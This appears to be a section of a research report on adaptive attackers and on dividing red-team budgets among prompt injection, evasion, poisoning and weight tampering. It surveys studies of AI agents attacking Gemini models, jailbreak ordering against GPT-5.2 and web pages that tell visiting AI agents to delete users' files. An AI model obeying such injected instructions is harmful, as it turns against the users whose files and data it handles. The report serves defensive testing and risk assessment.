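More than one team has found this result. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight prompt injection defences tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, and warns that a defence chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail once the attacker adapts to it.

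Some newer defences have done better, mostly because they don't rely on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, using its failed attempts to improve later ones over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to guard the secrets eventually failed. Only a filter written in ordinary program code held. It checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

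*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as sending email. A defence called Progent used fixed rules to decide which actions the agent could take. It cut the success rate of known attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack written to get around the rules succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

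The second figure is less reassuring than it looks. An adaptive attacker can always use the known attacks, so a special attack that does worse than those is a weak test of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template against one small model, and they say a stronger attack might still succeed.

Rules like these limit what a fooled model can do, but they don't make it harder to fool. They are valuable for a model that can send messages or delete files. They would help much less with a drone's vehicle detector, because the harm comes from the drone overlooking a missile launcher and leaving it alone, which limits on the drone's actions can't prevent.

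A defence can also look robust because the attack was too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist prompt injection, claims only that the method works against fixed attacks. It also tested an attack program that learns from its successes, but the program had none to learn from against most of the defended models. The paper therefore does not count this result as evidence of robustness. A red team that finds no successful attack in a month should be equally careful about lowering a route's score.

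### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Attacks on AI in everyday use are much cruder. Google's threat analysts searched an archive of billions of public web pages for known kinds of prompt injection. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of the injections they found came from individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. A few pages contained commands for visiting AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but the analysts thought these simple commands were unlikely to work. SecurityWeek reported that Google rated the attackers' sophistication as relatively low.

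However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's count of malicious injections grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint ran its own search and found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

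Searching public pages for known attacks works best for finding simple attacks aimed at everybody. It would miss an instruction that an intelligence service planted in one document for one army to capture. The figures are therefore decent evidence about attacks by pranksters and criminals, but very poor evidence about attacks by states.

Similar findings go back several years. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output, and many laboratory attacks depend on it. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify any real attackers who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding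 for software that watches networks for intruders, and adds that the most practical attacks there are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

But an attacker doesn't need gradients to adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. The people who beat every defence in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues also relied on trial and error. A red team can use Apruzzese and colleagues' finding to judge which tools to expect, but the finding doesn't show that attackers give up when their first attempt fails.

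Catalogues of real cases should also be used with some care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks, most of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a working product to show it was possible, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goal. An expert who estimated a technique's likelihood from its number of entries would partly be measuring what interests researchers.

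The evidence supports keeping some fixed defences but rejecting the scores that developers give them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks, and most attackers on the open web are unsophisticated. An attacker with only one target has more reason to adapt, as is also the case with ordinary software flaws.

### Who gets to rehearse

A terrorist group that botches an attack may lose its people, its materials and its secrecy. Someone whose prompt injection fails can usually try again a moment later, so they can still succeed eventually even if each attempt is unlikely to work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Only about 3 percent of the attempts worked, but some succeeded against every model.

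Repeated attempts don't guarantee success, though. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic, an AI company, for its older model Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the success rate with a hundred attempts would be more than 99 percent, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

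Military models in the field are closer to the terrorism case. The crew of a missile launcher can't test a hundred netting patterns on the drone overhead to see which one it mislabels. They get no direct feedback from the drone, and a failed attempt may kill them. Network intrusion detectors are also hard to study from outside, since their owners don't design them for outsiders to query. Attacks will succeed more often in experiments that give the attacker an immediate reply to every attempt than they would against such systems.

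An opponent can get around this by rehearsing on another system, ideally a captured drone. In the contest, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. If vehicle detectors behave the same way, which is uncertain, an opponent would learn little from a cheap commercial detector and a great deal from one that was harder to fool than the drone's.

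Keeping a defence secret may give only limited protection. Attackers who knew how MELON worked beat it 95 percent of the time, but those who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76 percent of the time.

Being able to rehearse attacks partly weakens the critics' argument about private knowledge. The US government in the 2000s couldn't test biological weapons on a city to see which would work, but a military program can attack its own detector as often as it likes. It also has the real model, while the opponent may have only a rough copy. A red team that is as skilled as the opponent and works as long can therefore learn most of what the opponent could learn about evasion by experiment.

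The argument applies fully to poisoning. An opponent who has slipped marked frigates into a navy's satellite pictures knows which mark fools the ship recogniser, while the navy doesn't know which mark to look for, or whether there is one. Nasr and colleagues note that other researchers have repeatedly broken defences against poisoning and backdoors too. For weight tampering, the important secret may be whether the opponent has an informant at the maintenance base, which the defender can't learn by testing the model.

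### When an AI model does the attacker's work

Switching to a new attack used to require a skilled person to invent it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how far AI can replace that person. They attacked the company's Gemini models and several open models.

In each of 100 test scenarios, an AI agent was carrying out a user's request, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker controlled some text that the agent would read and had to use it to make the agent do something unrelated, such as recording a made-up blood pressure reading. Sixteen attacking AI agents, in eight teams of two, worked on each attack. They shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each had up to 20 attempts, for a maximum of 320 in all. The table shows how often two of the target models were still unbeaten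 after the first 150 attempts.

| Model doing the attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 87% |

The three weaker attackers did about equally well. Switching to the strongest attacker cut the share of attacks Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted from about three-quarters to a third. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, but the strongest attacker still beat it in 34 of the 100 scenarios when given all 320 attempts. The leading open models resisted at most 5 percent of the time, even when attackers were limited to 150 attempts.

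A static likelihood score would go out of date here even if neither the defence nor the opponent's aims changed. An expert who saw Gemini 4 Argon resist every attack by the Flash models might reasonably have rated prompt injection as very unlikely to work. That rating would have been wrong as soon as the opponent could use a model as good as Argon.

The attackers also improved with practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacking model in 35 percent of scenarios when the attacker started without prepared strategies, but in only 5 percent when the attacker could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Treating attacks as separate events with a constant chance of success is therefore risky.

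Google's models would probably resist attacks better in normal use, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the models. They also chose harmless goals for the attacks, so that a model couldn't resist just by recognising a dangerous action. A model might refuse to delete files more often than it would refuse to record a blood pressure reading.

The experiment shows easier switching from one prompt injection to another, but it is weaker evidence about switching from evasion to weight tampering. The strongest attacker also scored 87 percent on a separate test of exploiting software flaws, which are one way to reach a model file, while the next best scored 54. But only five models took both tests, and none had to get into a computer that the owner keeps off every network. AI is likely to reduce the effort needed for attacks that consist mainly of writing text or code,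 but it will help less with attacks that depend on an informant.

### Estimating how often attacks will come

A red team can attack an AI model thousands of times and measure how often it succeeds at a given level of skill and effort, so experts no longer have to guess at every term in the formula. The estimate may be too low for better attackers, but it rests on far more evidence than anyone had for bioterrorism. Experts still have to use judgement to estimate the probability that a particular opponent will attack.

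In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts per year, than about the chance that an attack would succeed.

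Part of this difference comes from the questions themselves, because a probability can't exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no such limit. The difference is still a serious problem for a method that multiplies the numbers together. If one expert expects five times as many attacks as another, their risk estimates will differ by a factor of five even if they agree about everything else.

Murray and colleagues also had language models play experts. The models agreed closely with the human experts on probabilities but less well on quantities, where they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI. Their answers varied less than the humans' did, but agreement among copies of the same model is weak evidence of how often criminals will attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts may simply have been too much alike.

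The criticism that experts can't supply reliable attack probabilities therefore still applies, but to a smaller part of the calculation. It is most serious for military AI, where the defender may never learn how many attacks were attempted.

### New risk models for AI

Several researchers now want to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI. For ranking tests, it matters whether the attack probabilities in their models change when the defender acts.

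In the models that Murray and colleagues built, they change with the attacker's tools. There are nine models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, and each multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per successful attack.

Murray and colleagues first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder problems on two published tests of hacking skill. They repeatedly sample values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is. The AI available at the time raised the estimated harm for seven of the nine kinds of attack.

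These models go beyond a static score because the number of attempts can rise as AI improves. But defenders never react, and attackers never respond to a new defence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they think the models could easily include such effects.

An example with invented numbers shows how the omission could affect an estimate. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 8 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $80 million. A new defence halves the success rate to 4 percent. If nothing else changes, the harm falls to $40 million. If the groups make up for their failures by trying 15 times a year, it falls only to $60 million. If half the groups switch to another kind of attack and the rest still make ten attempts each, the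 harm in this model falls to $20 million, but some of the harm moves to one of the other eight models.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results could help defenders set priorities. However, leaving out how criminals respond to defences does the most damage when the results are used this way. A defence could look like the best investment because nobody has updated the part of the calculation that covers what criminals switch to in response.

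*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has a much broader aim, which is to have developers search systematically for ways general-purpose AI could harm society, including accidents, misuse and loss of control. An assessor can start from an aspect of the system, such as its ability to read outside documents, and trace a path step by step to a harm, or start from the harm and work backwards. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI agent consults, and the agent later follows instructions in it and sends confidential data to an outsider.

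They recognize that things change during an assessment. They compare AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and they warn that safety measures that work in testing may fail in use. But they are most concerned with how the AI itself adapts. In their account of how harm spreads, "adversarial exploitation" and "targeted misuse" are among the mechanisms that carry a risk from one step to the next. An attacker's decision is therefore one link in a chain, as it was in the bioterrorism event tree.

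Their likelihoods and severities are also deliberately coarse. Where there is little past data, they recommend broad bands, for example one for each factor of ten. Such bands are suitable for comparing a local nuisance with a national disaster, but they are too coarse for choosing among the three routes, because 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would all fit in a band from 0.1 to 1. So would the 0.75 and 0.25 that follow if the opponent switches in proportion after the developers fix evasion. The assessment wouldn't give evasion undeserved priority, but it wouldn't show the switch either.

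Neither proposal rules out a better treatment of attackers. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest modeling groups of connected risks with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. Murray and colleagues already use them for the steps of an attack. An assessor could add the defender's choice of fix to such a diagram and let the probability of each attack depend on it. Someone would still have to estimate how attackers would respond to each fix, which the experiments on AI models don't measure.

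## Dividing a red-team budget when some attackers adapt

A test planner can work from a rough estimate of the share of opponents who would change their attack after a fix. In the three-route example, the planner only has to judge whether that share is below 29 percent, between 29 and 52 percent, or above 52 percent.

### Three plans and two thresholds

Suppose a share *q* of opponents adapt, like the flexible type in the forecasters' version of the example, and the rest can attempt only evasion.

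If all the effort goes to evasion, the evasion-only opponents do no damage and the adaptive ones tamper with the weights, causing a loss of 10. Moving a small amount of effort *x* from evasion to weight tampering adds 4*x* to the loss from an evasion-only opponent and takes 10*x* off the loss from an adaptive one. The move is worthwhile if

10*q* > 4(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/7, or about 29 percent.

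It stays worthwhile until weight tampering has 40 percent of the effort and is no better for an adaptive opponent than poisoning. Reducing that opponent's damage by a further *x* takes *x*/6 more effort on poisoning and *x*/10 more on weight tampering, or 4*x*/15 in all. Taking that effort away from evasion adds 4 × 4*x*/15 = 16*x*/15 to the loss from an evasion-only opponent. This second move is worthwhile if

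*q* > (16/15)(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 16/31, or about 52 percent.

The planner can keep shifting the budget until evasion is as attractive to an attacker as the other two routes. This gives the minimax allocation of 3, 35 and 61 percent.

| Plan | Loss, evasion-only opponent | Loss, adaptive opponent | Expected loss if 20% adapt | If 40% adapt | If 70% adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on evasion | 0 | 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
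| 60% evasion, 40% weight tampering | 1.6 | 6 | 2.48 | 3.36 | 4.68 |
| Minimax allocation | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

A planner who trusts the original expert list will test only evasion, which is the right plan if fewer than 29 percent of attackers adapt. Brown and Cox's advice to choose the plan with the smallest worst loss leads to the minimax allocation, as does the game theorists' calculation. That allocation is right if more than 52 percent adapt. Forecasters would first estimate the share of attackers who adapt, and might then choose any of the three plans. Defenders of expert probabilities might also choose any of the three, if they ask for a separate set of likelihoods for each possible fix.

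Testing only evasion when every opponent adapts loses 6.13 more than the best plan, while using the minimax allocation when nobody adapts loses 3.87 more. The 60–40 split is never more than 2.13 worse than the best plan, so it is a sensible choice for a planner who doesn't know what share of attackers will adapt. Putting 53 percent into evasion, 4 percent into poisoning and 43 percent into weight tampering is slightly safer, since it is never more than 1.87 worse.

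The share depends on what opponents can do as well as what they want. An army whose camouflage netting has stopped working may badly want to alter the detector's weights, but if it can't reach the model files or the training data, it belongs with the evasion-only opponents. Intelligence about access is therefore more useful to the planner than a general opinion of how clever the enemy is.

The best split also depends on whether adaptive opponents can find out which fixes worked. If they can, the program should test only evasion when fewer than half of its opponents adapt, and test only weight tampering when more than half do.

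### The same choice with 47 cities

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, worked out a larger version of this problem. They used RAND's estimates of expected property losses from terrorism in 47 US urban areas, and the $675 million in grants that the government divided among those areas in 2004. In their model, a "strategic" terrorist sees the defences and attacks wherever the expected loss is greatest, while a "non-strategic" one attacks with fixed probabilities that the government knows. Each extra dollar spent on a city does less good than the one before.

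In one of their cases, the non-strategic terrorist is equally likely to attack New York or Chicago. A government that plans only for this terrorist defends those two cities and expects to lose $7.5 million. If the terrorist is strategic, however, it attacks undefended San Francisco, and the expected loss is $57 million. A government that plans for a strategic terrorist spreads the money over six cities and expects to lose $20.9 million from either type. The second plan has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of a non-strategic terrorist is below 73 percent.

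That was the lowest threshold in their main cases. When they varied the budget, the threshold stayed above 58 percent, although they acknowledge it can fall below half in extreme cases. They conclude that wrongly assuming a strategic attacker is usually the less harmful mistake.

Shan and Zhuang's main cases favour that conclusion because the non-strategic terrorist attacks the most valuable cities, which a plan built for a strategic terrorist protects anyway. In the three-route example, the opponents who don't adapt use the least damaging route, which the minimax allocation barely protects. If a planner can only choose between testing evasion alone and the minimax allocation, minimax is better when fewer than 61 percent of opponents use only evasion. A planner should therefore check whether the opponent's habitual attack is also one of the most damaging before relying on their higher figure.

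### How red teams choose their targets now

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of attacks through varied routes, with testers adapting their attacks as they learn about the system. It also recommends red teaming after the system enters service, because many of the worst failures are very rare, and warns that testers' assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. But its section on adversarial testing gives no rule for dividing effort among attacks, so each program has to devise its own.

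AI companies rank targets as well. According to *VCAO* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in operating systems, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model searched for exploitable flaws, it ran inside a program that ranked files. *VCAO* recasts this ranking as a Stackelberg game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using the same kind of game to allocate oversight of AI more generally. A ranking of files helps a tester search where flaws are likely, but an opponent may attack elsewhere.

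*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated red team built for a competition and compares several rules for choosing which category of harmful request to try next. Dividing the attempts equally among categories produced the lowest success rate. A more careful rule, designed to balance exploration with the use of earlier results, also divided them almost equally because there were too few attempts for the number of categories. The developers chose a simpler rule that sampled widely at first and specialised later.

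*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) bears most directly on the dispute over fixed rankings. It ranked 30 jailbreaks by their past success rates and tried them in that order on new requests, with at most five attempts per request. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fixed order succeeded for 77 percent of requests, but this fell to 19 percent after the experimenters added a filter called LlamaGuard. The top-ranked jailbreak dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked one became the best.

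The stale ranking explains only part of the fall. Even the most successful method, which used a language model's judgement and updated the order after each request, fell from 80 percent to 35 percent when the filter was added, because the filter stopped many attacks regardless of their order. Updating and better judgement together recovered about 16 percentage points that the old list missed.

The old list was still a useful starting point. With no defence in place and no record of past success to guide the order, trying the jailbreaks at random succeeded for only 19 percent of requests to GPT-5.2. Updating the order can also lower the success rate when the list is already good. On Gemma-4-26B, the fixed order worked on the first attempt 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a method that sometimes tried lower-ranked attacks to learn about them.

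Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied where to look for harmful mistakes by an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They gave each of 70 scenarios an impact score from 1 to 5, then replayed 824 recorded trials as if an evaluator were choosing them one at a time. With 50 trials, their adaptive method found 86 percent of the impact-weighted failures that an evaluator with perfect foresight could have found. Dividing the trials equally found 25 percent. A much simpler rule mostly picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate. It found 82 percent with 50 trials and did slightly better than the adaptive method with 100.

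These results support multiplying likelihood by consequence, as long as the likelihood is estimated from observed results and updated as new ones come in. However, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count a failure every time the same scenario fails, even though a red team that has already shown it can poison a supplier's data gains much less from showing it again.

*Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026) counted each success only once and found no benefit from feedback. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail, and smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain. The goal was for the tool to report the right kind of flaw in as many contracts as possible. Equal division wasted a growing share of the budget on contracts where more runs couldn't add a new finding, but the adaptive rules it tested did no better. The difference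 in counting may explain part of the disagreement with the airline study.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) had AI attackers look for real computers among decoys set by the defender. With a budget of $5, the adaptive policy confirmed 3.66 real computers on average, compared with 3.00 for fixed allocation and 2.33 for random choice. There were only three trials at each budget, so these averages could easily change.

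These studies show how testers can find more flaws with the same effort, which is useful however many opponents adapt. None of them includes an opponent who watches the red team and then picks a route, so a planner still has to judge separately what share of opponents will do this.

### A procedure for ranking tests

A planner can begin by listing the routes, with what each would require of this opponent and what the opponent would gain. For example, weight tampering might need an informant at the maintenance base and a year of preparation, and might hide one type of air-defence radar from every aircraft in the fleet. These estimates help separate adaptive opponents from evasion-only ones, because an opponent can't switch to a route it can't reach. They take analysts' time, and experts will disagree about what each route requires. The red team can expose a bad estimate by getting in with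 far less than the analysts thought necessary. If testers reach the model files within a week through a contractor's laptop, some opponents whom the analysts counted as evasion-only can probably adapt, and the planner should raise the share.

The experts should then state which defences each likelihood assumes. For example, they would write "0.6 for evasion against version 3 of the detector, with a human analyst reviewing the video" instead of "0.6 for evasion". They should also give a separate list of likelihoods for each fix the team might make next. Asking for these lists in advance roughly halved the loss in the earlier example of an opponent that switches in proportion. The work grows with the number of routes, so a program with a long list of routes could ask only about the few fixes it can afford next. If all the lists are the same, the planner should ask whether the experts think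 the opponent won't react or just copied their first answer.

The planner recalculates the ranking after every fix, and it can change a great deal. If the first round of work fixes evasion, the evasion-only opponents can do no harm, so the next unit of effort should go 37.5 percent to poisoning and 62.5 percent to weight tampering, whatever share of opponents adapts. If the first round fixes weight tampering instead, the next unit should all go to evasion when fewer than 40 percent of opponents adapt. When more than 40 percent adapt, 40 percent of the effort should go to evasion and 60 percent to poisoning.

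Recalculating the order of tests interrupts work. If poisoning drops to third place after a team has spent a month getting permission to attack a supplier's network, the planner should consider the disruption and wasted work before changing the order. An order that never changes after several fixes suggests that somebody is reusing old numbers. If the order reverses after every test, the planner is probably giving too much weight to single results.

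Choosing some of the tests at random provides a check on the ranking. If the random tests find serious flaws as often as the ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping. Random choice also makes it harder for an opponent, or for developers who want to pass, to guess what the team will try. The drawback is that many of the random tests will be poor. In the three-route example with 40 percent of opponents adaptive, taking a tenth of the effort from the 60–40 plan and spreading it evenly over the routes raises the expected loss from 3.36 to 3.45, a modest increase for the information gained.

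Some effort should also go to attacks that nobody has listed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) cites an argument by Apostol Vassilev that no fixed set of safeguards can protect an AI system against every possible attack. In the paper's own model, the defender can keep finding and repairing flaws, and chooses how much to invest in this before the attacker decides how hard to search. Vassilev's argument doesn't show that a small reserve of test time will find an unlisted attack. No study here gives a size for that reserve, so a figure such as a tenth of the budget would be a guess.

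The reserve is hard to defend in a budget meeting, since an unlisted attack has no score and a month of looking may produce nothing. It is most likely to fail because listed tests run late and the team uses the reserved time to finish them, so that by the end of the year nobody has looked for anything new. Logging the reserved hours separately would reveal this. A run of incidents or outside research reports about unlisted attacks is also a bad sign, especially if the team's own open-ended searches found none of them.

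Finally, the red team needs permission to change its method when a defence blocks it. If the developers retrain the vehicle detector on one netting pattern, the testers should look for a second pattern that gets through before anyone calls evasion fixed. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are the best argument for this step. This kind of testing needs more skilled people and has no natural end, so the planner should set a limit in hours or attempts before it starts. The Department of Defense notes that repeated attacks wear out equipment, and a program may have to buy extra systems for testing. If a report lists twenty nearly identical attempts as blocked, the team didn't use its permission to adapt.

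The last step also affects the arithmetic, because the thresholds of 29 and 52 percent assume that a given share of effort gives the same chance of a lasting fix on every route. If fixes for evasion usually fail against a new netting pattern, effort there saves less, and the planner should move away from evasion at a lower share of adaptive opponents. For example, if full effort on evasion worked only half the time, each unit of effort there would save 2 instead of 4, and the first threshold would fall from 29 percent to about 17 percent.

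### A fixed list is easier to audit

Program managers have a good practical reason to prefer a fixed list. A contract can require the system to stop forty-eight of fifty named attacks, so the contractor knows what it has promised and can price the work. An auditor can count the results, and the program can run the same tests on next year's version, or on two competing products, and compare the scores. Under the procedure above, two honest red teams might test different things and reach different verdicts, and a contractor that failed could reasonably complain that it had been assigned a tougher team.

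But the contractor can train against a list it has seen. A contract based on MetaSecAlign's near-perfect score against fixed attacks would have been easy to audit but paid for very little protection from the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, says in a presentation of the Pentagon's AI test guidebook that evaluation will have to go beyond the conditions tested, and that this will change the cost and schedule of tests.

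The fixed list works well for rerunning old attacks, which developers need to do on every retrained version anyway. A program can keep the list for that purpose, and the contract can demand a stated pass rate on those attacks. For the rest, the contract can specify the red team's hours, skills and access to the system. A contractor can price hours, and an auditor can check that the team worked them. As an illustration, a program might split 1,000 hours into 300 for the fixed list, 500 for the current ranking, 100 for random tests and 100 for unlisted attacks.

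The auditor would also need a record of each ranking, with its date, the defences it assumed, the likelihoods, and the reason for any change. With that record, an auditor who didn't know the best attack on a radar warning receiver could still see that the team had fixed a weakness to evasion in March but was using February's likelihoods in June. An outside office could draw the random tests and keep the draw sealed until testing begins, so that the team couldn't choose them afterwards.

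Deciding whether the system has passed is harder, because a requirement that the red team find nothing is easier to meet with a weak team. A better requirement would state what the system must withstand. For example, it could require that attackers with a copy of the detector and 200 hours succeed in no more than one scenario in twenty. The Department of Defense similarly advises programs to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. The result will still vary with the team's skill. Testing the same system with two teams would show how much it varies, at roughly twice the price. Neither side can price the repair of an unknown flaw in advance, so a contract could provide hourly pay, up to a limit, for the developer to fix whatever the red team finds.
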